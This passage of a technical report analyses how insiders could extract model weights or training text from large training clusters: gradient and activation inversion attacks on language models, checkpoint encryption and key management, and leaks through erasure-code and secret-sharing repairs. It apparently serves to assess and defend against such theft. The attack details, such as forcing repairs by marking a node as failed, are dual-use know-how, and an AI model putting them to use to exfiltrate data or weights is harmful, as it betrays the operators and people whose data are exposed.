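The same experiment implies that the first layers of a checkpoint are especially valuable, because anyone who has them may be able to read the activation traffic. Politis and Pappas split the 12-layer model between a client, which ran the first six layers, and a server, which ran the rest. The client sent one activation vector per token, and during training the server sent gradients back. They were concerned with a client that doesn't trust the server, but pipeline parallelism inside a cluster produces the same kind of traffic.

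The attacker watched the connection without altering the traffic. He ran 32 known passages through his copy of the model's first layers to learn which activations go with which tokens. Then he guessed the hidden text from left to right, keeping the guesses whose activations best matched the observed ones.

| Traffic he could see | Tokens recovered | 32-token passages recovered without error |
|---|---|---|
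| Activations only | 94.2% | 13.7% |
| Activations and gradients | 97.4% | 37.8% |

The small gain in accuracy per token greatly increases the share of whole passages recovered, because every token in a passage has to be right. If errors were independent, the chance of getting all 32 tokens right would rise from 0.942³², about 15%, to 0.974³², about 43%, which is close to the measured results. When the split came after the third layer, 97.4% of tokens and 43% of whole passages could be recovered from activations alone.

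This attack has an advantage in a large run because activations travel separately for each token, so a huge batch doesn't blur them. The main obstacle is that the insider needs a copy of the first layers. A model trained from scratch has no public version, so the copy would have to come from a recent checkpoint. GPT-2 has only 124 million parameters, and Politis and Pappas caution that larger models and longer texts may leak more or less.

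### How gradients reveal text

Gradients depend on the training text, and anyone with the weights can calculate the gradient a given text would produce. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) describes the classic form of gradient inversion, in which the attacker starts with random data and adjusts it until its gradient matches the observed one.

Newer methods use the structure of the gradient. Inside the model, each token is a vector, and the length of that vector is the model's hidden dimension. Take a layer with three inputs and three outputs, and a token with the vector (2, 1, 3). Training sends an error signal back for each output, say 1, −2 and 3. The layer's gradient is the vector multiplied by each signal in turn:

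(2, 1, 3),  (−4, −2, −6),  (6, 3, 9)

All three columns of the gradient point along the same line as the original vector. The attacker knows every token's vector, so he can look for one that lies on this line. If the batch contains two tokens, the columns lie in the plane through their two vectors, and most wrong tokens lie outside it. With three different tokens, the columns generally fill all three dimensions, so the test can't rule out any token. In a real model, the test works as long as the batch has fewer tokens than the hidden dimension, which is usually several thousand.

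*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) builds on this test and uses several layers at once. It assumes that the attacker knows the current weights, the number of passages and the length of each. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) generates many candidate texts and searches for a small set whose gradients add up to the observed gradient.

Both of these attackers see the gradient of a single participant in federated learning, in which several parties train a model together and share gradients instead of data. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the average gradient over many participants. When its method confirms a sentence, it subtracts that sentence's gradient from the total and searches what is left. In one test with 128 sentences, the first pass found 51 and later passes found another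 49.

| Experiment | Model size | Text behind one gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalikman and colleagues | 4 billion | 4 passages of 16 tokens | Token overlap of 99 out of 100 |
| Kalikman and colleagues | 4 billion | 8 passages of 16 tokens | Token overlap of 92 out of 100 |
| Li and Li | 6 billion | 16 film reviews, up to 512 tokens each | Overlap in the right order of 76 out of 100 |
| Shrikanth and colleagues | 160 million | 128 sentences, up to 16 tokens each | 78% of sentences exact |
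| Shrikanth and colleagues | 160 million | 512 sentences, up to 8 tokens each | 41–43% of sentences exact |

Li and Li also report recovering meaningful text from batches of 128 reviews. In their best reported result, Shrikanth and colleagues recovered 80.2% of sentences exactly from gradients covering up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. With still more text, recovery falls towards zero.

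Some of their other claims are weaker. They claim 100% precision, meaning that every sentence the method accepts is genuine, but in their tests precision fell to 80% for texts of up to 64 tokens and to 67% for texts of up to 96. They also report that three earlier methods, including Li and Li's, never recovered an exact sentence, even from small batches. But Li and Li report perfect scores for batches of four on one of the same collections of film reviews, so the comparison may understate how well the older methods work. The full attack works only on models with a particular layer design.

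### What changes in a large run

The biggest difference is the amount of text that contributes to each gradient. A large model might plausibly have a hidden dimension of 16,000 and train on 8 million tokens per step. The number of tokens in the summed gradient would then be 500 times the hidden dimension, far beyond the range in which any of these attacks recovered exact text.

However, an insider may be able to see gradients before the cluster finishes summing them. In common forms of all-reduce, the first messages carry pieces of each data-parallel group's separate gradient. With six groups, as in the Solar Open run, each gradient would cover about 1.3 million of the 8 million tokens, still about 80 times the hidden dimension. With a thousand groups, each would cover only 8,000 tokens, or half the hidden dimension. A single machine's memory or outgoing link could then contain or carry gradients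 within the range of the attacks, at least by this count.

Splitting the model across GPUs makes the attacker's job harder. Kalikman and colleagues use the gradients of up to 15 layers, while a single GPU in a large cluster may hold only part of a few layers. The attacks also rely mainly on layers near the input, so tapping a machine that holds later layers would be much less useful. But Li and Li analyse the gradient separately for each of the layer's attention heads (units that work in parallel), and tensor parallelism often splits a layer by head too, so one GPU's slice might still reveal something about the training data.

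The attacker also needs the weights that the cluster used to compute the gradient. Participants in federated learning receive them in every round. In a training cluster the weights change at every step, so he would have to read them from memory or use the latest checkpoint, which could be hours old. The experiments with exact weights don't show how much less effective the attack would be with an older checkpoint.

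Lower numerical precision offers little protection. When Kalikman and colleagues stored the gradients in a 16-bit format common in large runs, the attack's score for four passages fell only from 99.1 to 94.5. Deliberate noise weakened the attack more, but operators would have to add it.

Checkpoints also contain Adam's running average of recent gradients, which with the usual settings mostly reflects the last ten steps or so. Because this average mixes about ten times as much text as a single step's gradient, it is even harder to invert in a large run. A small fine-tuning job is much closer to the conditions of the experiments. It may train on private text that a company would want to protect, in batches of a few dozen short documents, and it often starts from a public model whose weights the attacker can download.

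## Does encrypting stored data stop an insider?

An insider who reads storage nodes learns much less if the nodes hold only ciphertext (encrypted data) instead of plaintext (the original checkpoint or training text). But the cluster must decrypt the data to use it, so the insider can look for a place where the plaintext reappears, or for a way to use the key. How hard this is depends on which part of the system encrypts the data.

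### Drives, storage servers and training software

Many drives encrypt everything they store with a key stored inside the drive. The machine unlocks its drives when it starts up, and from then on they decrypt whatever any program reads, so data leave the drive as plaintext. This encryption helps only when someone removes a drive, but that is a real risk. *Inkpack* (Bel, Chang and colleagues, 2018) cites a study that found recoverable data on 78% of drives bought on eBay or Craigslist. If nobody has set an unlocking password, the drive also decrypts for anyone who plugs it in, and Bel and colleagues warn that a thief might obtain the drive's key.

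The file system or object store can also encrypt the data. Its software runs on the storage servers and encrypts each file before writing it to a drive. The servers therefore need the keys, and their memory holds the plaintext. The plaintext also crosses the storage network to and from the servers, unless something else encrypts the connection.

The training software can encrypt data before it reaches the storage system. If each machine encrypts its part of a checkpoint in main memory before sending it to the file server, the plaintext exists only on the GPU machines. It appears there again when the machines reload the checkpoint after a failure. Training text stays unencrypted for longer because the machines keep it in memory while they train.

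Encrypting on the GPU machines shouldn't slow a run much. Solar Open's checkpoint saves ran at about 72 GB per second, or 1.2 GB per second per machine, and a single modern processor core with built-in AES instructions can encrypt several gigabytes per second. Compression is a more awkward problem. Ciphertext looks random, so the storage system can no longer compress it, and any compression has to happen before encryption.

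Newer designs keep extra checkpoint copies in a neighbouring machine's memory. These copies never pass through a storage server, so neither drive encryption nor storage-server encryption covers them. The training software can protect them by encrypting each copy before it leaves the machine.

None of these methods hides how much data there is. Someone who sees a 14 TB encrypted checkpoint can divide by 14 bytes per parameter and conclude that the model has about a trillion parameters.

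### A separate key for every checkpoint

Companies often keep their most important keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally and is designed never to release them. Such a device is far too slow to encrypt 14 TB itself. The usual solution is envelope encryption, which uses a new data key for every checkpoint and a master key to protect the data keys:

1. The training software asks the module for a data key. The module generates 32 random bytes and returns them in two forms, one plain and one encrypted with the master key. The encrypted form is called the wrapped key.
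2. The software encrypts the checkpoint with the plain data key.
3. It erases the plain key from memory and stores the wrapped key next to the encrypted checkpoint.
4. To load the checkpoint later, the software sends the wrapped key to the module. The module checks whether the requester has permission, unwraps the key and sends back the plain form.
5. The software decrypts the checkpoint.

Someone who copies the whole storage system also gets the wrapped keys, but can't unwrap them without the module. However, an insider whose account has permission to unwrap data keys can use the module to do it, without stealing the master key. The module can record each request, but as in Linwei Ding's case, records help only if somebody acts on them.

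Saving and loading checkpoints can require different permissions. A training job needs new data keys every few hours but needs to unwrap an old one only after a failure. If its account can normally only request new keys, an intruder on a GPU machine can read the current model in memory but can't decrypt the hundreds of earlier checkpoints in storage.

### Which insiders each layer stops

The table shows whether each kind of encryption, used alone, keeps an insider from reading a checkpoint. "Root" means full administrative control of a machine.

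| Insider | Drive encrypts | Storage server encrypts | Training software encrypts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief who takes a drive | Yes, if he can't unlock it | Yes, if the keys are elsewhere | Yes |
| Storage administrator | No | Usually no | Yes, unless he can use the keys |
| Network operator | No | No | Yes, for saves, loads and repairs |
| Root on a GPU machine | No | No | No |
| Researcher with job rights | No | No | No |

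A storage administrator usually controls the servers that decrypt the data, so he can read the decrypted data. Encrypting the data in the training software stops him only if a different team manages the keys. In a small company, the same few people may manage both the storage and the keys.

An insider with root on one GPU machine can read that machine's share of the model, which was about a tenth in the Solar Open run. If all the machines use the same data key, the insider can also take that key from memory and decrypt the other nine tenths in storage. Giving each machine's part its own key would prevent this, but it would complicate the permissions, because the machines would need to obtain each other's keys when a restart divides the model differently.

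No layer of encryption stops the researcher, because the job he runs decrypts the checkpoint for him. But he rarely needs a copy of the file. RAND (2024) points out that most uses of a model don't require flexible read access to all its weights, so a developer can put the weights behind an interface that makes them hard to copy. The researcher could then run tests and see the results without being able to open the file.

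### Encrypting before or after erasure coding

Suppose the file is again a = 3 and b = 4, with arithmetic modulo 5. The GPU machine draws two random key numbers, 4 and 2, and adds them to a and b to get the encrypted symbols a′ = 3 + 4 = 2 and b′ = 4 + 2 = 1. The storage system then applies the same erasure code as before.

| Node | Content | Stored number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a′ | 2 |
| 2 | b′ | 1 |
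| 3 | a′ + b′ | 3 |
| 4 | a′ + 2b′ | 4 |

When node 1 fails, its replacement downloads the symbol 1 from node 2 and the symbol 3 from node 3, and subtracts to get 2. Neither the helpers nor the replacement needs the key. Someone who watches the repair learns both encrypted symbols, but all 25 possible files are still equally likely, because each fits exactly one pair of key numbers. He could read all four nodes and every repair without learning more about the file. With AES in place of the random key numbers, the secrecy would be computational, but it would still hold however many nodes he read.

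Now suppose that the system codes the plain file first and each node encrypts its own disk. Node 2 holds b = 4 and adds its key, 2, so its disk contains 1. Node 3 holds a + b = 2 and adds its key, 4, so its disk also contains 1. If the helpers sent these encrypted numbers, the replacement would calculate 1 − 1 = 0, which is wrong because the keys are still mixed in. So the helpers decrypt first and send 4 and 2. The replacement subtracts, finds a = 3 and encrypts it with its own key.

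Although all the disks are encrypted, this repair puts the entire file, decrypted, in one machine's memory. If the connections between nodes are not encrypted, the file also crosses the network unencrypted. With the Reed–Solomon code that Facebook used, every repair of a single lost block would bring together ten decrypted blocks. Encrypting the connections would stop the network operator from reading the data, but not someone with root access to the replacement node.

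The safer order is common. *How to Best Share a Big Secret* (Shor, Yadgar and colleagues, 2018) says that many distributed storage systems assume users have already encrypted their data. But a storage system can't enforce this, and users who rely on drive encryption get the weaker order. A company that says only that it encrypts data at rest could be using either order.

### Who can use the keys

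If data are encrypted before coding, an insider needs both the ciphertext and the key to read them. *AONT-RS* (Resch and Plank, 2011) describes encryption as a special case of secret sharing with two shares, the ciphertext and the key, both of which are required. Encryption therefore protects the data from an insider only if that person can't get both.

One way to guard the key is to require two people to approve its use. This suits rare requests, such as exporting a checkpoint to another company or changing who has access, better than routine work. Solar Open's training run failed only about twice a week, so its operators could perhaps have approved every restart, though 480 GPUs might have stood idle while they looked for a second person at night. A run like Llama 3's stops every few hours, so an automatic account has to fetch the keys, and anyone who controls that account avoids the two-person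 check. Colleagues may also approve each other's requests as a favour, without checking them.

Another way is to split the master key with Shamir's scheme. Suppose the key is s = 3 and four officers hold the shares 2, 1, 0 and 4 from the earlier example, so that any two of them can use the key together. For a 32-byte key, the four shares take up only 128 bytes in total. The weak point is the machine where two officers combine their shares, because whoever controls it then has the whole key. Some cryptographic methods avoid this by letting the officers jointly unwrap a data key without assembling the master key.

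An insider who stays for years might still collect one share now and another later. *Secure Archival is Hard... Really Hard* (Smith, Tabassum and colleagues, 2024) describes a remedy called proactive secret sharing, which changes the shares without changing the secret. In the example, the officers add the values of a second random line, which passes through zero, to their shares. If that line has slope 2, its values are 2, 4, 1 and 3.

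| Officer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Added | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| New share | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Any two new shares still give 3. The first two give a slope of 0 − 4 = 1 and an intercept of 4 − 1 = 3. But a thief who combines officer 1's old share, 2, with officer 2's new one, 0, gets a slope of 3 and the wrong intercept, 4. To prevent any one person from controlling the change, every officer contributes random numbers and sends a piece to every other officer. Smith and colleagues consider this very resource-intensive for whole archives, because the shares are as large as the data. For a 32-byte key, it takes almost no resources.

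A company can also have the module release data keys only to approved jobs. The module might check the job's account, its code version and, on suitable hardware, an attestation of the running software. This prevents a researcher from requesting a key and decrypting the file on a laptop. The protection depends on how carefully someone reviews the approved code. If a researcher can change where a training job writes its checkpoints, or add a line that saves an unencrypted copy, the module will release the key to a job that leaks the model.

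### Changing keys

Operators replace keys regularly and when they suspect someone has stolen one. With envelope encryption, replacing the master key takes little work, because the module only has to unwrap the data keys and wrap them again. For Solar Open's 523 checkpoints, with one key each, replacing the master key would mean rewriting well under a megabyte. Bel and colleagues describe the same trade-off in storage systems that use a "lockbox", their term for an encrypted copy of the real key. Operators can easily change the key to the lockbox, but if the real key leaks, they must re-encrypt the data.

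The time that takes depends on the storage. If Solar Open's file server could keep up the 72 GB per second of a normal save, it could write all 680 TB of the run's checkpoints again in under three hours. Old checkpoints on tape are a different matter. Smith and colleagues calculated how long some large tape archives would need just to read all their data once:

| Archive | Size | Time to read |
|---|---|---|
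| Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 80 PB | 6.75 months |
| European weather centre (ECMWF) | 37.9 PB | 10.35 months |
| CERN | 230 PB | 8.3 months |

Writing the data back would at least double these times, and leaving some capacity for normal use could easily double them again.

Re-encryption also doesn't protect ciphertext that an insider has already copied. If he has the old key, he can read his copy. If he doesn't, he can keep it in case someone breaks the cipher, an attack known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Smith and colleagues point out that older standards such as DES have been broken. The attack is probably a bigger worry for training data than for weights, because medical records can be sensitive for a lifetime, while a model may be obsolete in a few years.

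It is often best to destroy the keys for old checkpoints. If the operators delete every copy of a checkpoint's data key, nobody can read any copy of the checkpoint, including those on stolen drives. If they no longer need most of a run's 523 checkpoints, they can make the unneeded ones unreadable this way in seconds, provided that nobody has kept the data keys.

### Hiding the key in the data

Encryption keys are inconvenient to store, and losing one means losing the data. Some designs therefore use no separate key and rely instead on an intruder being able to read only a limited number of nodes.

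AONT-RS, which Resch's employer Cleversafe developed in 2007, is based on the cryptographer Ron Rivest's all-or-nothing transform. The transform scrambles a file so that anyone with the entire output can easily reverse it, but anyone missing part of it can't. Canetti, Dodis and colleagues define this more precisely. For some number ℓ, a reader with limited computing power who sees all but ℓ bits of the output learns nothing about the input.

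A toy version shows how it works. Take a = 3 and b = 4 and draw a random key, 2. Encrypt by adding the key to a and twice the key to b, which gives 0 and 3. Next, add up the ciphertext to get 3, add this sum to the key to get 0, and put the result at the end. The output is

0,  3,  0

Someone who has all three numbers adds the first two to get 3, subtracts that from the last to get the key, 2, and decrypts. Anyone missing the middle number can't compute the sum, because that number could be anything from 0 to 4, and each value gives a different key and a different a.

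AONT-RS encrypts with AES and replaces the sum with a cryptographic hash, a function that condenses any file into a short string. Changing even one bit of the file gives a completely different string. The software appends a known value to the file, encrypts both with a random key, combines the key with the hash of the ciphertext and adds the result to the end. It then cuts this package into k slices and computes the other n − k slices with a Reed–Solomon code. The known value lets a reader check that nobody has altered the slices.

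Any k slices are enough to recover the file. Resch and Plank describe a system for the Museum of Broadcast Communications that needed any 10 of 16 slices. It stored 40 TB of data in 64 TB of raw space at eight sites across the United States. If each site held two slices, an intruder would have had to get into five sites to recover a file.

In their tests, AONT-RS wrote 109 MB per second in its fast version and 71 MB per second in its more secure one, compared with 214 MB per second for unprotected storage. The processor was the bottleneck, so these speeds are a poor guide to performance on current machines with built-in AES instructions. In Shor and colleagues' later comparison, only hardware-accelerated encryption was faster to compute than the best secret-sharing method.

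Russ Weeks objected on a mailing list that the strength of AES no longer matters much, because an attacker who gets k slices onto nodes he controls can read the data. Resch (2009), replying in *cleversafe says*, considered it an advantage that the system had many of the properties of Shamir's scheme without needing as much storage. Both are right, but the design suits the museum's eight sites much better than a training cluster. Shor and colleagues stress that such schemes assume separately managed nodes, which a cluster often lacks.

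The scheme also has two technical weaknesses. Smith and colleagues warn that if someone breaks either the cipher or the hash, an attacker could recover plaintext from a single slice. Chen, Laing and Martin (2016) report in *Revisiting and Extending the AONT-RS scheme* that the scheme leaks information about very small files. This could happen if, for example, a 60-byte package is cut into ten slices of 6 bytes each. Someone with nine of them can try all 2⁴⁸ values of the missing slice and use the known value to recognise the right one. Checkpoint blocks of 256 MB are much too large for this attack, and Chen and colleagues also propose a way to prevent the leakage.

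### Short secret sharing

Krawczyk, in *Secret Sharing Made Short*, had already solved a similar problem in 1993. With Shamir's scheme, every share is as large as the secret. Krawczyk's method uses it only for the key:

1. Encrypt the file with a random key.
2. Spread the ciphertext over n nodes with an erasure code, so that any k pieces are enough to recover it.
3. Split the key into n shares with Shamir's scheme, so that any k shares reveal it.
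4. Give each node one piece of ciphertext and one share of the key.

For a file of size S and a key of size K, each node stores S/k + K, where k is the number of nodes needed to recover the file. In Krawczyk's example, any three of five servers can recover a database. His method needs 66% more space than the database, while Shamir's needs 400% more.

If the cipher is secure, the data on k − 1 nodes reveals nothing useful. Suppose someone had a program that could use that data to tell two possible files apart. They could break the cipher by taking a ciphertext whose key they don't know, cutting it into pieces with the erasure code, and giving the program k − 1 of them along with random numbers in place of the key shares. Real shares from k − 1 nodes are random numbers too, so the program would work just as well. This argument doesn't depend on a hash function, which is one reason to prefer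 the method to AONT-RS.

The scheme depends on sending the key shares privately, as Krawczyk emphasises. In a cluster, one GPU machine would send all n shares across the storage network each time it saved a checkpoint. A network operator who recorded k of them, with the matching pieces of ciphertext, could reconstruct the checkpoint. AONT-RS has the same problem, so both schemes still need some keys, to encrypt the connections.

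Aureliano, Cohen and D'Oliveira (2025), in *Optimal Computational Secret Sharing*, reduce the space further. They replace the random numbers that Shamir's scheme uses to hide the key with parts of the ciphertext, which the nodes have to store anyway. This works because a good cipher's output is indistinguishable from random numbers. Each node then holds (S + K)/k, and they prove that no scheme of this kind can do better under reasonable assumptions about the cipher. In their example with a secret of 1,024 bits, a key of 256 bits and three nodes of which any two suffice, a share takes 1,024 bits with Shamir's scheme, 768 with Krawczyk's and 640 with theirs. The saving over Krawczyk's scheme matters for small secrets, but for a 14 TB checkpoint that needs ten nodes, it is only about 29 bytes per node.

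### Inkpack

Inkpack, the design by Bel and colleagues, protects against thieves who take drives and may also have stolen a user's password. Software on each drive draws a random key and combines it with the user's secret to make the encryption key. It encrypts the file, splits the random key with Shamir's scheme, spreads the shares over other drives, and erases both keys from memory. One configuration uses eight 32-byte shares, any seven of which can rebuild the random key. To decrypt the file, a thief needs seven of the drives holding shares, the encrypted data and the user's secret.

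If the system has 100 drives and an insider takes seven at random, the chance that all seven hold shares of a particular key is 8 divided by the number of ways to choose 7 drives from 100, or about one in two billion. But if the system splits a 14 TB checkpoint into about 55,000 files of 256 MB, each with its own key and its own choice of drives, his chance of getting at least one key rises to about 1 in 37,000, though each key decrypts only one file.

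In Bel and colleagues' prototype, splitting or rebuilding a key took around 50 microseconds. Writing the eight shares to hard drives took 433 milliseconds, which is negligible for a save that lasts 18 seconds. More seriously, the eight-share configuration survives the loss of only one share. An erasure code that tolerates six failed nodes is of little use if two failures can destroy the key. Splitting the key so that any 10 of 16 shares can rebuild it would fix this and add just 256 bytes.

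Bel and colleagues exclude system administrators from the attackers they consider, and assume that nobody can listen to the network. The drive that handles a request holds the complete key in memory while doing so. Inkpack therefore protects well against a technician who takes drives home, but much less against an administrator or a network operator.

### One checkpoint, sixteen nodes

The table compares the designs for a 14 TB checkpoint on 16 nodes, any ten of which can recover it. Inkpack leaves the choice of erasure code to the storage system, so the table assumes the same ten-of-16 code for Inkpack's ciphertext. It also assumes that eight of the 16 nodes hold key shares.

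| Design | Total storage | Stored content that reveals the checkpoint | Is watching one repair enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed–Solomon code, no encryption | 22.4 TB | 1 node for part of it, 10 for all | Yes |
| Encryption before coding, key elsewhere | 22.4 TB | The same, but only with the data key | Not without the key |
| AONT-RS | 22.4 TB | 10 nodes | Yes |
| Krawczyk | 22.4 TB | 10 nodes | Yes |
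| Aureliano and colleagues | 22.4 TB | 10 nodes | Yes |
| Inkpack | 22.4 TB | 7 nodes with key shares for part of it, 10 for all, and the user's secret | Not without the user's secret |
| Shamir's scheme for the whole checkpoint | 224 TB | 10 nodes | Yes |

The keys and key shares add at most 512 bytes if the checkpoint has a single key. Shamir's scheme takes ten times as much storage as the others because it offers perfect secrecy, but that secrecy requires truly random numbers, 126 TB of them for this checkpoint. Shor and colleagues found that true random-number generators are too slow for real storage systems. Software normally stretches a short random seed into a long sequence instead, which makes the secrecy only computational. Krawczyk made the same point about most practical uses of secret sharing. In such cases, the extra 200 TB of storage adds little protection.

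The designs that keep no key elsewhere do poorly in the last column. To rebuild a node under a Reed–Solomon code, the replacement downloads ten slices, which is exactly the number AONT-RS requires to recover the file. The same is true of Shamir's scheme, and of the two short secret-sharing methods if the replacement also rebuilds its share of the key from ten others. An insider with root on one replacement node would therefore get the whole checkpoint from a single repair, even though stealing nine drives from the same system would reveal nothing.

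## Why can repairing a failed node reveal more than the node stores?

Suppose four nodes hold the Shamir shares 2, 1, 0 and 4 of the secret 3, and the fourth node fails. The simplest repair copies two surviving shares to the replacement, say the 2 and the 1. As before, these two determine the line, with slope 4 and intercept 3, so the missing share is 3 + 4 × 4 = 19, or 4 modulo 5. The intercept is the secret, so anyone who reads the repair traffic learns it, even though the failed node held only one share and the replacement keeps only one.

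If the replacement node downloads enough to recover the file, no scheme can hide any part of the file from someone who reads the download, as Pawar and colleagues point out. Adding more random numbers to the file doesn't change this.

A repair can't use fewer than k helpers either, as Stinson and Wei (2016) prove in *Combinatorial Repairability for Threshold Schemes*. If k − 1 nodes could rebuild another node's share, they would have k shares and could compute the secret, which the scheme is supposed to prevent. A safer repair therefore has to change what the helpers send.

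### Mixing the shares first

Stinson and Wei describe a method in which the helpers scramble their shares among themselves before sending anything to the replacement. In the example, the missing share equals 3 times the first share plus 3 times the second, modulo 5. The repair goes as follows:

1. Node 1 multiplies its share, 2, by 3 and gets 1. It splits this into two random numbers that add up to 1, say 4 and 2, keeps the 4 and sends the 2 to node 2.
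2. Node 2 multiplies its share, 1, by 3 and gets 3. It splits this into 1 and 2, sends the 1 to node 1 and keeps the 2.
3. Node 1 adds 4 and 1 and sends the result, 0, to the replacement. Node 2 adds 2 and 2 and sends 4.
4. The replacement adds 0 and 4 to get its share, 4.

The two numbers that reach the replacement are random except that they add up to the share, so someone who reads them learns only the share. The method still depends on private links between the helpers. A network operator who sees all four messages can work out that node 1 kept 0 − 1 = 4, so its tripled share was 4 + 2 = 1 and its share was 2. The operator can find node 2's share in the same way and then compute the secret.

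The method takes k² messages, each as large as a share. If any ten nodes can recover a 14 TB checkpoint stored with Shamir's scheme, one repair would send 100 messages of 14 TB each, or 1,400 TB. For a 32-byte key, the same repair would send only 3,200 bytes.

### The trade-off between storage and repair traffic

Regenerating codes were invented to reduce repair traffic, but they also limit what someone reading that traffic sees. In *Network Coding for Distributed Storage Systems*, Dimakis, Godfrey and colleagues (2008) challenged the common belief that rebuilding one coded piece requires as much traffic as the whole file. In their codes, each of d helper nodes sends β symbols, usually sums of what it stores, and the replacement node keeps α symbols.

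The most data such a system can hold, B symbols, follows from a worst case. Suppose k nodes fail one after another, and each replacement has all the earlier replacements among its helpers. A user then recovers the file from these k nodes. The first gives him at most α symbols, because it stores no more, and at most dβ, because it downloaded no more. The second received β of its symbols from the first, so it can add at most (d − 1)β new ones. The third can add at most (d − 2)β, and so on. Adding up the contributions gives

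B ≤ Σ min(α, (d − i)β), for i from 0 to k − 1.

In the earlier example with four nodes, k = 2, d = 3, α = 2 and β = 1. The bound is min(2, 3) + min(2, 2) = 4, the size of the file.

For a given file, a designer can reduce α by increasing β, or reduce β by increasing α. MSR codes store as little as possible per node, so α = B/k, and each helper sends β = α/(d − k + 1). MBR codes need the least repair traffic and have α = dβ. Gao and Shum (2026) calculate the trade-off for k = 4 and d = 8, with each helper sending one symbol, in *Regenerating codes with minimal disk I/O cost*.

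| Code | File size | Node stores | Replacement downloads | Extra symbols downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSR | 20 | 5 (25.0% of the file) | 8 (40.0%) | 3 |
| In between | 23 | 6 (26.1%) | 8 (34.8%) | 2 |
| In between | 25 | 7 (28.0%) | 8 (32.0%) | 1 |
| MBR | 26 | 8 (30.8%) | 8 (30.8%) | 0 |

With an MSR code, a replacement node downloads (k − 1)β more symbols than it stores, as Shah and colleagues show, and anyone reading the repair traffic sees those extra symbols too. With an MBR code, the replacement stores everything it downloads, so the repair traffic reveals no more than the node's disk.

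The next table applies the formulas to the 14 TB checkpoint on 16 nodes, any ten of which can recover it. The regenerating codes use all 15 surviving nodes as helpers.

| Code | Each node stores | Total storage | One repair downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed–Solomon, simple repair | 1.4 TB | 22.4 TB | 14 TB |
| MSR | 1.4 TB | 22.4 TB | 3.5 TB |
| MBR | 2 TB | 32 TB | 2 TB |

The MSR code cuts repair traffic to a quarter without using any more storage, while the MBR code needs nearly 10 TB more. *Erasure Coding for Distributed Storage* (Balaji, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) notes that an MBR code always takes up at least twice the file's size, and that the storage industry places a high value on low overhead. An operator who chooses a code on cost alone is therefore more likely to pick one whose repairs reveal more than the failed node stored.

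### One extra symbol

A small MSR code shows how much harm one extra symbol can do. It encodes two secret symbols, s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 4, and two random ones, r₁ = 4 and r₂ = 2, again modulo 5.

| Node | Content | Stored numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s₁ + r₁, s₂ + r₂ | 2, 1 |
| 2 | r₁, r₂ | 4, 2 |
| 3 | s₁ + 2r₁, s₂ + 2r₂ | 1, 3 |
| 4 | s₁ + 3r₁, 4s₂ + r₂ | 0, 3 |

Any two nodes are enough to recover both secrets. A single node reveals nothing, because a separate random number hides each of its symbols.

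When node 1 fails, each survivor sends the sum of its two numbers. The replacement receives 1, 4 and 3, and can use them to compute node 1's old content, 2 and 1. But someone who reads the repair traffic can subtract twice node 2's message from node 3's. Node 2 sent r₁ + r₂, and node 3 sent s₁ + s₂ + 2r₁ + 2r₂, so the random numbers cancel and leave s₁ + s₂ = 4 − 2 = 2. This sum doesn't reveal either secret, but it leaves only five of the 25 possible pairs.

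A scheme that protects stored shares therefore may not stay secure when a designer adds an efficient repair method. *Repairable Threshold Secret Sharing Schemes* (2014) reports that directly combining Shamir's scheme with a regenerating code for four nodes, any two of which can recover the secret, does not give perfect secrecy. Stinson and Wei describe a different four-node scheme, built on MBR codes, that does. It repairs a share with three messages instead of the four that the mixing method needs, but each share is three times as large as the secret.

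### Two replacements, six equations

Repeated repairs can leak the file even when each repair downloads no more than the node stores. Pawar and colleagues show this with four nodes, any three of which must be enough to recover the file. Each node stores three symbols, and a replacement downloads one symbol from each of the three surviving nodes. The bound gives a file size of 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 symbols.

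The system uses random network coding, in which every node stores sums of the file's symbols with randomly chosen multipliers. The method is attractive because nodes can make repairs without central planning. Each of the four original nodes stores three random sums of the file's six symbols. When node 4 fails, each of the three survivors sends one new random sum of its stored data to node 5, which replaces node 4. When node 5 later fails, the same three survivors each send another random sum to its replacement, node 6.

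An insider who watches both repairs sees six sums of six unknown symbols. With high probability, none of these sums can be derived from the others, so the insider can solve for all six symbols and recover the whole file.

In this example, any two of the original nodes also hold six random sums, which will usually reveal the file without any repair. Repair makes the insider's job easier because he no longer needs access to two machines at once. Nodes 5 and 6 fill the same slot in the system, so someone who controls that slot only has to wait for a second failure. He may not have to wait if he can unplug the machine or mark it as failed.

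According to *On Secure Distributed Data Storage Under Repair Dynamics* (Pawar, El Rouayheb and Ramchandran, 2010), mixing random symbols into the file beforehand would not prevent this. The random symbols would be among the six unknowns, and the insider would solve for them along with the data. In the same system, a code that restores an exact copy of the failed node can keep one symbol secret.

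### Repairs that differ each time

Random network coding leaks data because it uses functional repair, which doesn't restore exact copies. Huang, Parampalli and Xian (2015) warn in *On Secrecy Capacity of Minimum Storage Regenerating Codes* that someone who keeps reading collects more equations with each new version and may eventually retrieve the data by solving them.

For the 14 TB checkpoint with an MSR code, each repair downloads 3.5 TB. If the helpers send new random sums every time, four repairs of the same slot could be enough to reveal the whole checkpoint. Recovering the data from these sums takes only ordinary linear algebra, because storage systems apply the code separately to small chunks of the file. If repair is exact and the helpers send the same symbols each time, the later repairs reveal nothing new.

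Most regenerating codes use exact repair, according to Balaji and colleagues. But exact-repair codes can't reach every point between MSR and MBR in the trade-off, so Gao and Shum use functional repair, which reaches them all when every surviving node helps. Their code keeps working through any number of repairs, and each helper reads only the symbols it sends. They designed it to save disk reads and network traffic, but it would expose data to someone who reads one slot through many repairs.

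Exact repair alone isn't enough, because the data downloaded during repair can change even when the stored content doesn't. Shah and colleagues point out that in some codes, what a helper sends depends on which other nodes are helping. If one helper is busy during the second repair and another node takes its place, an insider reading the traffic may see new sums.

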